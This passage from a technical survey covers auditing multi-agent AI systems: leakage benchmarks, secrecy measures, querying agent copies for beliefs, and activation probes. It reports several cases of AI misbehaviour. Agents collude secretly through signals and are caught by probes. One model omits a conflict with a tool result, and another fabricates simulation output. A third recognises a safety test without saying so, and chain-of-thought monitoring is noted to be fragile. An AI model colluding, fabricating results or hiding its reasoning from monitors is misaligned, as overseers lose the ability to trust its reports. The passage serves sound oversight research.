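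Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested language models on a more realistic version. Each of several "defender" agents held a different table. In one scenario, the tables linked customer numbers to names, customer numbers to purchases, and products to health conditions through insurance claims. A questioner that queried all three could work out that John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, was monitoring himself for one. Qwen3-32B played the questioner in 119 scenarios that covered both sensitive and harmless inferences. It received a correct plan for each, so the results approximate the most a questioner could extract.

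The defenders started with only an instruction to reason step by step. In one alternative, each defender also estimated what the questioner already knew and wanted. In another, the defenders pooled their histories of questions and answers and voted, and a single objection could block an answer. The table gives the percentage of sensitive inferences that failed, followed by the percentage of harmless ones that succeeded.

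| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Estimating the questioner's knowledge and aims | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Pooled histories and a vote | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

In the first row, the questioner got the right answer from the Qwen defenders 68.9% of the time for both sensitive and harmless inferences, and the two Gemini figures also match each other. These defenders apparently didn't distinguish between the two kinds of inference, so most of the failures in that row may be the questioner's own mistakes, though Patil and colleagues count them as blocked. The vote preserved more harmless answers than the second defence did, probably because the defenders pooled their histories and could see what the pieces would add up to, which an auditor also needs to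 see.

### Counting disclosures between agents

A newer benchmark, *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), covers plain disclosure with 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 private fields, of which experts judged three necessary. Five models did each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator that delegated to a worker. Any unnecessary field that appeared, word for word or in paraphrase, counted as a leak.

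Across 4,979 valid runs, messages between the agents leaked information in 68.8% of runs, and the final answer did in 27.2%. In 41.7% of runs, about three-fifths of those with any leak, the agents' messages leaked information but the final answer was clean, so an audit of final answers alone would miss these leaks. The leak rate for messages between agents ranged from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large. All five models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

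Half the tasks involved no attacker, and in those the leak rate for messages between agents was 69.3%, slightly above the overall figure. The leaks seem to come from ordinary delegation, in which a coordinator passes on more than the worker needs. The exact rate is less certain, because a separate test of four agent frameworks, also without attackers, found only 28 to 35%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks, but their own 69.3% came from tasks without attackers. The choice of tasks is a more likely explanation.

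A count of disclosed fields also doesn't measure what the receiver infers. If the worker already knew a patient's date of birth, receiving it again counts as a leak, although it taught the worker nothing. The count is zero even if two permitted fields together imply a diagnosis. *Loose Lips* (2026) introduces a benchmark for dialogue between agents with persistent memory, which could combine information from separate conversations.

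### Secrecy as the absence of knowledge

Some audits only need to establish whether an agent could have learned something it was not allowed to know, not how much leaked. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, by Halpern and O'Neill, defines secrecy in terms of possible worlds. In the strict version, agent A keeps its situation secret from agent B if B can never rule out any situation A might be in. By this standard, the maintenance agent keeps the pump's condition secret, since neither "hold" nor silence rules out either condition.

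Their probabilistic version is closer to what most people mean by a secret. It requires the other agent to assign the secret the same probability whatever it has seen. The pump's condition fails because the receiver's probability depends on whether "hold" arrives. For a receiver that has ruled out neither condition, every message must have a likelihood ratio of 1, which an auditor can check without knowing the prior. Secrecy can also apply to some facts and not others. If an agent sends one of the two random bits, it reveals that bit, but the sum stays secret until the other bit arrives.

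### What a limited reasoner can use

The measures so far assume a receiver that extracts everything a message contains. An encrypted message shows the difficulty. It may determine an opponent's plans completely, and so have high mutual information with them, but be useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a set of prediction rules, $\mathcal{V}$, that the receiver is able to carry out. For a message *M* and a secret *S*, the *usable information* is

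$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(M \to S) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(S) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid M).$$

Each *H* is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the best rule in the set assigns to the true answer. The first *H* is computed without the message and the second with it. If the set contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when someone just rearranges a message. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. Usable information also depends on the receiver's limits. In Chu and Shen's work, a table contained more usable information for the receiver when the reasoning limit was longer.

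*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of this measure for single cases, which is negative when the receiver would have predicted better without the message. For a receiver that understands the policy and has an even prior, "hold" provides log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits when the pump is faulty and −1.32 bits when it is sound. The average over all cases is 0.278 bits, the same as the capacity. For the receiver that has the policy backwards, the average is −0.92 bits. If the auditor can measure what the receiver believed, the difference between the two averages shows how much the receiver lost by misreading its sender.

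Usable information is defined relative to one kind of receiver, so a low value doesn't guarantee that a message is safe. A stronger model may later read the saved logs and infer more from them.

### Whether worst-case bounds flag too much

If the maintenance agent writes "cracked casing" only when the casing is cracked, the likelihood ratio is infinite, which is the worst possible score, even though this is exactly the message the receiver needs. Issa and colleagues note that local differential privacy is often considered pessimistic, and that it is infinite for a channel that only occasionally passes on the truth and otherwise visibly fails. The bounds can also rest on implausible priors. "Hold" multiplies the probability of a fault by almost 4 only for a receiver that thought a fault nearly impossible, while for a receiver with a prior of 50% the factor is 1.6.

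Acting on every flag would lower success rates. When Patil and colleagues had Gemini defenders estimate the questioner's aims, harmless successes fell from 65.9% to 52.9%. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a filter that removed unnecessary fields from internal messages and memory in 120 tasks. It cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4% but also lowered task success from 78.6% to 73.9%.

These are good reasons not to block messages based on a worst-case bound, but an auditor can use the same bound to clear them. If a message's likelihood ratio is close to 1, no receiver that understood the policy could have learned much from it alone, so the auditor doesn't need to know anyone's prior. A high ratio only means that the message needs a closer look. The auditor can then ask whether the receiver was entitled to the information, and replace "all priors" with a defensible range. With priors between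 0.1 and 0.5, "hold" multiplies the probability of a fault by at most 3.1. However, the auditor has to test everything the receiver had together, since either of the two random bits would pass on its own.

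## Asking agents what they believe

An auditor can ask a copy of the receiver what it concluded from "hold", whereas the message policy shows only what "hold" allowed it to conclude. The conversation is a poor guide because agents often don't voice what they would answer in private. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds, including three adversaries instructed to keep asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each of the other seven the question in a separate call that never entered the chat. In turns after an adversary had spoken, these seven gave the false answer privately 51.6% of the time but endorsed it publicly only 19.7% of the time.

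### The procedure

1. Save the receiver's context as it stood just before "hold" entered it, and again just after, before the receiver wrote anything in response.
2. Start several copies from each saved point, with the live agent's model version and settings. Block their outgoing messages and any tool that could change something outside.
3. Ask every copy the same question, such as "What is the probability that pump 4 is faulty?"
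4. Compare the average answers before and after, taking account of how much the copies in each group differ.
5. Compare the change with the one that the exact calculation predicts.

Suppose the copies' answers average 0.50 before the message and 0.70 after it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. With 20 copies in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 0.14 to 0.26. The exact calculation gives a rise of 0.30, so the receiver moved too little. With five copies in each group, the interval would be about 0.05 to 0.35, which includes 0.30, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the receiver had moved too little.

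The receiver's odds went from 1:1 to 7:3, so it treated "hold" as if its likelihood ratio were 2.3 instead of 4.

Researchers cannot question a copy of a person, and Yamin and colleagues point out that stating a belief can influence what a person does next.

### Scoring rules

Economists who ask people for probabilities often pay them according to a *proper scoring rule*, which makes honesty the best policy. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counting a fault as 1 and a sound pump as 0. A receiver that believes 0.8 and reports 0.8 expects a penalty of

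$$0.8 \times (1-0.8)^2 + 0.2 \times (0-0.8)^2 = 0.16.$$

Suppose an agent believes a claim has a 0.8 probability of being true, and its penalty is the squared difference between its report and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). It expects a penalty of 0.16 if it reports 0.8, and 0.20 if it reports 0.6 or 1.0. In general, the expected penalty for reporting *r* when the belief is *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)², which is lowest only when *r* equals *p*. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) defines a rule as *strictly* proper if the honest report is the only one that minimizes the expected penalty. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, the agent would expect 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and only 0.20 for reporting 1.0, so it would do better by exaggerating.

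All this assumes that the respondent wants a low penalty. A person whose pay depends on it probably does, but a model that reads about the rule in a prompt gets no payment, and the auditor has no easy way to make a promised reward credible. Yamin and colleagues asked for the same medical probabilities with a plain prompt and with one that announced scoring by squared error. The announcement changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as asking again did, but it changed Llama 4 Scout's considerably more. The stronger models may have already been reporting honestly, or they may have ignored the rule, so mentioning a rule gives an auditor little extra assurance.

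Scoring rules affect models when developers use them as rewards in training. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained forecasting models with five proper rules. All five reward honesty in theory, but the resulting models differed in calibration and in how they used the probability scale. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), if developers combine a logarithmic score with a reward for correct answers, an answer that is less likely to be right can sometimes have a higher expected reward. Using the Brier score instead avoids this.

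### A debugger for beliefs

*Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a debugger built around private queries and tests it on a simulated medical case. GPT-4o played a paediatrician, a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist, each created by a role prompt. It also played a parent who challenged the doctors and a laboratory that released test results only after a doctor ordered the tests. The doctors wrote to a shared medical record.

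The child had suddenly developed severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Doctors disagree about PANDAS, a proposed condition in which a streptococcal infection triggers such symptoms, so the role prompts gave the agents different priors. Given the same initial record, the rheumatologist agent considered an infectious cause plausible and the neurologist agent was sceptical.

Each boundary between appointments serves as a *breakpoint*, where the experimenter can pause the simulation, question an agent privately, or replay an appointment with something changed. There are seven controls:

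- documents the agents read beforehand
- how much of the medical record they see
- the wording or answer format of the query
- the order of the appointments
- the laboratory results
- the agents' persona or tone of voice
- prompts that make them reflect on contradictions

Changing one control at a time helps show what changed an agent's belief. When Moore and colleagues gave every agent a bulletin about the American Academy of Pediatrics making infection-triggered syndromes a research focus, all the specialists except the neurologist changed their stance.

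Changing only the query also changed the stated belief. One version asked whether the paediatrician believed in an infectious trigger. Another asked for the ten likeliest diagnoses and the best of them, and a third asked for diagnoses and then the stance. (PANS, in the table, is a broader syndrome that does not require a streptococcal infection.)

| Appointment | Stance only | Diagnoses only | Diagnoses, then stance |
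|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sceptical | Viral pharyngitis | Sceptical |
| 2 | Sceptical | PANS | Sceptical |
| 3 | Sceptical | PANS | Sceptical |
| 10 | Sceptical | PANDAS | Sceptical |
| 15 | Neutral | PANDAS | Believes |

Moore and colleagues think the word "diagnoses" made the model reason like a detached detective instead of a cautious paediatrician. They may be right, but the questions also differ in meaning. A doctor can name a diagnosis as the most likely of ten and still doubt it, because its probability may be only 30%. The first and last columns are fairer to compare because they use the same scale. They differ only at the final appointment, and with one answer per cell, that difference could be chance.

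They also write that the paediatrician's diagnostic actions diverged between the first two versions. A query that stays out of the conversation can't change what the agent does later, so either the runs differed by chance or the query leaked into them. An auditor can check for leaks by running the system with and without the queries. Moore and colleagues' debugger stores responses and reuses them whenever a prompt recurs, so the two runs should match word for word. (The auditor then has to switch the store off to measure random variation, or twenty copies will all return the same answer.)

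Another experiment put the three specialists in all six possible orders, with 16 appointments in each series and three runs of each order. The agents' belief in an infectious cause, on a scale from 0 to 10, generally rose over the appointments. Only the rheumatologist, when seen first, raised the paediatrician's score significantly. Rheumatologists gave higher scores when the child had seen the neurologist before the psychiatrist than in the reverse order. These order effects don't prove bad reasoning. A sound reasoner should reach the same conclusion from the same evidence in any order, but here the order of the specialists could also change the evidence, because a test result appeared only after a doctor had requested the test.

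The study used only one synthetic case and a model from 2024. The case did not specify how probable each finding was under each diagnosis, so there was no exact posterior to compare the agents' beliefs with. The experiments show that stated beliefs changed, but not whether they changed by the right amount. A 15-appointment run took up to 200 model calls and cost about 70 cents, so the method is affordable.

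### Priors and beliefs about other agents

An auditor can also use the context saved before the message to ask for the receiver's prior. *Consilience* (2026), which deals with groups whose members each hold part of the evidence, includes a suitable prompt. The prompt gives the agent the task, the possible answers, the shared information, its own private information and an empty transcript. The agent must then assign each answer a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1.

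For a message late in a conversation, the auditor uses the transcript up to that message instead of an empty transcript. Asking the agent afterwards what it used to believe is a poor substitute, because its context now contains the message. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) treats questions such as "What did X believe before turn 5?" as a separate test of memory.

To catch a receiver that has the message policy backwards, the auditor should also ask other copies how likely the maintenance agent is to send "hold" when a pump is faulty and when it is sound. If the answers are reversed and the copies report 0.20 after "hold", the receiver reasoned correctly from a mistaken belief about the sender's policy.

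An auditor may also need to know what one agent thinks another believes. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) prompts an agent to list what its partner can learn from the dialogue and what the partner plans to do. Numerical answers are easier to check. For example, if copies of the maintenance agent expect the receiver to put the probability of a fault at 0.8, but copies of the receiver say 0.3, the maintenance agent overestimates how seriously the receiver took its warning.

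Questions of this kind can easily give a copy ideas that the live agent never had. In the three-file example, agent 2 drew a false conclusion because it had not considered that there might have been a private tip. If the auditor asks a copy whether agent 3 could have tipped off agent 1, the copy will consider that possibility. It is safer to begin with an open question, such as how agent 1 could have known its result, and to put the specific question to different copies.

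### Whether the answers fit together

Even without knowing the true answer, an auditor can check whether an agent's probabilities are consistent with each other. Before the message arrives, the receiver's probability of a fault should equal the average of what it would believe after "hold" and after silence, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. For the pump, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which matches the receiver's initial probability. Yamin and colleagues ran this check on medical cases by withholding one fact about each patient. The language models were usually much less consistent than a conventional statistical model, and none of them was consistently the best. For a sequence of observations, the corresponding requirement is the *martingale property*, which means that an agent shouldn't expect its probability to rise or fall on average. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites earlier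 experiments in which language models violated it.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measures belief updates from the probabilities that models assign to text, without asking them questions. One example compares "Jane Austen" with "William Shakespeare" as the ending of "My favourite author is", with and without an earlier remark about preferring social observers. The observed update is the change in the log odds of the two names when the remark is included. The expected update is the log of the likelihood ratio, which depends on how probable the model finds the remark after each name. The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the observed and expected updates, here over 6,460 combinations.

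The coefficient was positive for every model in five families. It was 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters, and its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906. But the coefficient is itself a correlation, so it doesn't measure how far the beliefs move, and a model whose beliefs always moved half as far as they should would get a perfect score of 1.

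The slope of observed against expected updates measures how far the agents' beliefs moved. Exact updating gives a slope of 1, and the ten models that Imran and colleagues list had slopes between 0.30 and 0.48. At 0.48, "hold" would roughly double the odds of a fault instead of quadrupling them. A receiver with a prior of 0.2 would then end at 0.33 and leave the pump running, when it should have reached 0.50 and stopped the pump. The real shortfall may be smaller, because errors in measuring the likelihoods also flatten the slope. Imran and colleagues tested only models that had at most 15 billion parameters and lacked the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so these figures may not apply to the agents in a current system.

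Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models for probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate chat, a 55% chance that someone else would. Anyone who sold the model a ticket on each outcome at those prices, with the winning ticket paying $1, would collect $1.05 and pay out $1. A set of bets that loses the agent money whatever happens is called a *Dutch book*.

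Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 scenarios. Ten scenarios checked whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 1, ten whether a narrower event got a higher probability than a broader one, and ten whether two wordings of one question got the same answer. When each question had its own chat, more than half the scenarios produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and check. When related questions shared a chat, the rate fell for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

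Despite this result, sending out-of-band queries to separate copies is still the better way to find out what the receiver believed at a given moment. The test counted every discrepancy, however small, and the models' answers varied randomly, so some of the Dutch books probably came from noise that averaging over copies would reduce. The better results within one chat are also easy to explain, because a model that can see its earlier answer can subtract it from 1.

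To measure the distance from an exact reasoner, Filbry and colleagues invented proteins for models to identify from experiments. They gave the models the prior and every relevant probability distribution, so the correct posterior was computable. The distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where *p* is the exact posterior and *q* is the model's. It is zero when they match. In one case, the exact posterior was 0.967 for one protein and 0.033 for another. Gemma 4 31B without its reasoning mode answered 0.643 and 0.357, a divergence of 0.46 bits. With reasoning, it got both figures right.

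That case was typical. Without reasoning, all five models tested drifted far from the exact posterior within a few experiments. The models also chose which experiment to run next, so the errors accumulated. In both this task and a game of 20 Questions, they ended up assigning the right answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than the exact reasoner did. With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior on the simpler protein problems.

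Harder problems needed a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning but no way to run code, described a simulation it had not run and made up the output. It gave one protein a probability of 0.85 when the right figure was 0.26. Once it could run code, it answered 0.27.

As with replays, an auditor should therefore question copies that have the same reasoning mode and means of calculation as the live agent. Trying both modes can also be useful. If only the copies that reason at length reach 0.80, the receiver was able to draw the inference but may not have done so.

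### Whether the question creates the answer

The main objection to asking agents what they believe is that the query may produce a number that played no part in the live run. A receiver that reads "hold" may go straight to its next action without estimating any probability, yet a copy of it will give one when asked. The effects of wording and reasoning lend this objection some support. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies a guessing game in which a model must choose a secret target and keep to it. The model's belief may drift to another target while its answers remain consistent with each other, so the target it names when asked may not be the one it started with.

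As one check, the auditor can vary the format of the question, asking some copies for the probability that the pump is faulty, others for the probability that it is sound, and others to choose from a list of conditions. A bias that affects the answers equally before and after the message largely cancels out when they are compared. If the size of the change depends on the wording, the finding holds only for the wording used.

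Controls can show whether the answers depend on the message. Some copies should receive a neutral message in place of "hold", such as a notice that the shift log has been saved. Whoever classifies free-text answers should not know which copies received which message. In Huang and colleagues' control groups, which had no adversaries, only 0.6% of agents finished with the false answer, so the repeated questions did not cause its spread. A language model classified the answers, and a second model from another family agreed with it on 87.5% of the 200 it checked, after weighting.

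Huang and colleagues also reworded the question and put it to copies of the agents from the saved discussions. The original question had asked for an answer based on the agent's knowledge and the discussion, so an agent might have been summarising what others said. When asked for their own view, the copies kept 86.4% of the false answers, and hiding which earlier messages were their own made no difference. In 13.7% of cases, a copy said the group had settled on the false answer but gave the true one as its own, so the copies could tell a question about the group's answer from one about their own. The new wording reduced the share of false answers from 69.8% to 54.8% for Gemma 4, but only from 74.0% to 71.2% for GPT-OSS-120B.

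Repeating each version on many copies shows whether such differences exceed random variation. But even a stable answer that clearly depends on the message doesn't prove that the live agent had reached it before anyone asked. Proving this requires evidence from the agent's behaviour or internal activity. Without such evidence, the auditor should report that 20 copies, asked just after the message, gave an average probability of 0.70, not that the receiver believed it.

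## Reading beliefs from a model's internal activity

Copies of the receiver gave an average probability of 0.70 after "hold", but the live receiver may never have estimated a probability. An auditor can use its internal activity to check without asking it anything. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. The auditor can recompute these activations from the saved record and search them for what the receiver concluded from "hold".

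### How to build a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, such as whether an agent believes a claim. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) built probes that predict what characters in short stories believe.

1. **Write cases that settle who believes what.** In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement follows, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." Each case has two labels: whether the statement is true, and whether Noor believes it.
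2. **Collect the activations.** Zhu and colleagues ran the model Mistral-7B-Instruct on each story and statement. They saved the activations of every attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) at the last token.
3. **Train the classifier.** For a head with activations *x*, the probe estimates the probability that a label is "yes" as
$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}},$$
where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The weights define a direction in the space of activations.
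4. **Test it on new cases**, including new kinds of case.
5. **Change the activations.** Push them along the probe's direction while the model works, and see whether its answers follow.

Many heads showed whether the statement was true. Most did no better than guessing on what Noor believed, but a group in the middle layers got over 80% right. The table shows how well Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek-7B, answered questions about the character's belief after Zhu and colleagues shifted the models' activations. Each cell gives three percentages: correct answers when the character saw the change, correct answers when the character missed it, and stories with both versions right.

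| Push | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 / 33 / 31 | 73 / 47 / 37 |
| In a random direction | 97 / 33 / 32 | 72 / 49 / 40 |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96 / 30 / 29 | 73 / 50 / 42 |
| Towards "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85 / 66 / 58 | 63 / 74 / 38 |

The third row shows why decoding a belief does not prove that the model uses it. The probe could read the character's belief from some heads, yet pushing along its direction changed little. Activations carry forward a great deal of information about the text, whether or not anything later in the network depends on it, and a probe will pick up whatever correlates with its labels. (The null result isn't proof of the opposite either. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a stronger signal for the truth drowned out the push.)

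The last row is better evidence of use, at least for Mistral. DeepSeek improved on mistaken characters but got worse on well-informed ones, and the share of stories where it got both versions right hardly changed. The push may just have made DeepSeek more likely to say that characters are mistaken.

The direction also worked on new tasks. When Mistral had to predict a character's next action, using the direction from the belief task raised its score for characters with mistaken beliefs from 30% to 40%. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar probes in a model that takes video as input.

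### How a model tracks what characters believe

A probe can locate information about a belief without explaining how the model computes it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains much of that computation for a simple kind of story. For example, Bob fills one opaque container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that character couldn't know.

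The researchers mainly copied activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the right answer to the first story is "coffee", the second drink mentioned. A second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so its answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the last token's activations from the run on the second story into the run on the first. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying them from a layer after the 56th changed the model's answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which is the right answer to neither story.

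The answer "beer" makes sense if the model at that stage holds a pointer to the first drink mentioned but hasn't yet looked up which drink that is. Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a *lookback*. The model labels characters, containers and drinks by their order of appearance, and stores the labels together at the drink's token. When asked about Carla, the model retrieves the order label of the right drink, then uses that label to retrieve the drink itself.

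Another lookback handles who can see whom. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model links that sentence to the question and adds Carla's actions to Bob's beliefs. Copying activations from such a story into one where Bob can't see her changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. An auditor would want to examine this step when one agent misjudges what another knows, as agent 2 did when it overlooked a private tip.

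The experiments used only questions the model had answered correctly, while an auditor is mostly interested in the ones it got wrong. Zhu's and Prakash's studies are also both about characters in a story, and neither tests what a model comes to believe from another agent's message.

### Readers that produce words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a more flexible tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The activations replace some of the words in the prompt and are followed by a question in ordinary English. The oracle's training tasks include recovering nearby text and answering questions about the system prompt. An oracle trained this way may be good at identifying what an agent read but poor at identifying what the agent inferred from it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026)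 describes how fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, which also makes a "no" hard to interpret.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not need labelled questions. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and after training, the pairs recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

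One of their cases comes close to a belief formed from a message. Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence the output, supported this account. The model's activations contained both numbers, although it reported only 491. Trusting its own result over the tool's may have been reasonable for easy arithmetic, but it should have mentioned the conflict. This is a single case, and the message came from a tool rather than another agent.

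The descriptions often include false claims about the text the model has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They could directly check only claims about the text, because there is no record of a model's beliefs to compare the descriptions with. An auditor should test a description by other means before relying on it.

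Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change in activations affects the words a model goes on to produce, averaged over 1,000 prompts. For a given activation, this gives a ranked list of words that it makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time.

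Another of their experiments shows that a concept readable in a model's internal activity can affect some tasks but not others. The model read passages in various languages, and the name of the language appeared in its word lists about equally often whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal activity made it say that a Spanish passage was French, and name Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Similarly, the word "faulty" might be readable in the receiver's activity and determine what a copy of the receiver says when asked, yet have no effect on whether the receiver stops the pump. The auditor therefore has to test whether changing the signal changes that specific action. None of these experiments involved a message from another agent.

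### Probes on several agents at once

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, ran a probe on every agent in a group and combined the scores to detect secret collusion. They trained the probes on committee discussions and tested them on a blackjack game in which colluders signalled to each other. In all four open-weight models, the best method had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random colluding case above a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents colluded without being told to.

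The colluders in the training data had all received an instruction to collude, and the honest agents had not. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) therefore added agents who received the same instruction and a note that they had decided to refuse. A probe built with Rose and colleagues' method failed to separate colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers among its counterexamples scored 1.00, but most of the signal came from what the agents had been told. The score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the context, and to between 0.75 and 0.80 on a code-review task and with two other models.

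Removing text also gives a probe unfamiliar input, which could account for part of the drop. Mohsin and Rahman have a better comparison, in which agents with identical prompts chose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices still separated colluders from refusers with the instruction removed, with a score of 0.73. The activations seem to contain the decision, but the signal is much weaker than it appeared from the first scores.

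An auditor should read the receiver's activations before the receiver acts, because a probe applied afterwards may only detect the action. A rule that only checked for votes in favour of the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it.

The agents in both studies read each other's messages, but the labels recorded only whether the agents colluded, not what they concluded from a message. A probe for the receiver's belief about the pump would need its own training data.

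### Separating a belief from its surroundings

When the receiver reads "Pump 4 is faulty", a probe's score may rise because the receiver now believes it, because the receiver thinks the maintenance agent believes it, or because the sentence is in its context. These usually go together, so a probe trained on ordinary cases can't separate them. Zhu's stories have this weakness, since the text that makes a statement true also tells the model so. An auditor could train and test on cases like these instead:

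| What the receiver sees | Sentence "Pump 4 is faulty" | Sender believes it | Receiver should believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintenance agent inspects the pump and writes the sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent writes the sentence in an announced drill, after the pump has passed inspection | Yes | No | No |
| The agent finds a fault and writes "hold", but a log that only the receiver can see records a tested, sound replacement | No | Yes | No |
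| The agent reports a clean inspection, then the receiver alone sees a seal burst | No | No | Yes |

A probe that responded only to the sentence, or only to the sender's belief, would be right about the receiver's belief in half of these cases. A simple probe that combined the two could be right in three quarters of them, so the auditor should look for a higher score than that or add the other four combinations. Each case needs many wordings, with some kept back for testing.

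Each possibility also has its own control:

- **A sentence in the context.** Keep the sentence and remove the reason to believe it, as in the drill. Then keep the reason and remove the sentence. The score should follow the reason.
- **The sender's belief.** Give one agent information that the other lacks. A probe for the sender's belief should not respond to the burst seal.
- **The receiver's own belief.** Reach the same probability by different routes. A receiver told that half of such pumps are faulty should be at 0.80 after "hold", and one told that four in five are faulty should be at 0.80 before any message. The probe should give both the same score.

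The auditor can then shift the activations. Shifting them along the direction for the receiver's own belief should change whether the receiver stops the pump but not its answer about what the maintenance agent thinks. Shifting them along the other direction should change that answer but not whether the receiver stops the pump, and a random shift of the same size should change neither.

The labels in the table are what the receiver should believe, which may differ from what it does believe. The auditor should therefore train the probe on cases so clear that copies of the receiver give the expected answers, before applying it to the disputed message. This assumes that a probe trained on clear cases also works on a disputed one, and Rose's partial transfer is a reason to be cautious about that.

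### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out a *chain of thought*, reasoning that comes before the answer. An auditor can read it without a probe, and it comes from the live run, unlike answers from copies of the model. If the receiver wrote "'hold' means hold course, so I'll leave the pump running", the auditor has good evidence of how it read the message. The sentence still might not have caused the action. An auditor can test this by editing the sentence and replaying the run.

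If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention an inference, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't make it. Sonnet 4.5 went from webs to spiders to eight legs without writing anything down, and inferring "stop the pump" from "hold" is no harder. In one of Fraser-Taliente's cases, Opus 4.6 took a safety test that gave it an opportunity for blackmail. Its written reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test, but the descriptions of its activations did.

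Some evidence suggests that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Rose and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, one by Baker and colleagues and one by Korbak and colleagues, as showing that monitoring it is fragile under optimisation pressure. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude models of different sizes to concentrate on something, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept appeared more often in the larger models' activations. This doesn't directly test how easy their reasoning is to monitor, but an auditor can learn less from what a model writes if the model can work out more without writing it down.

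### Who can use these methods

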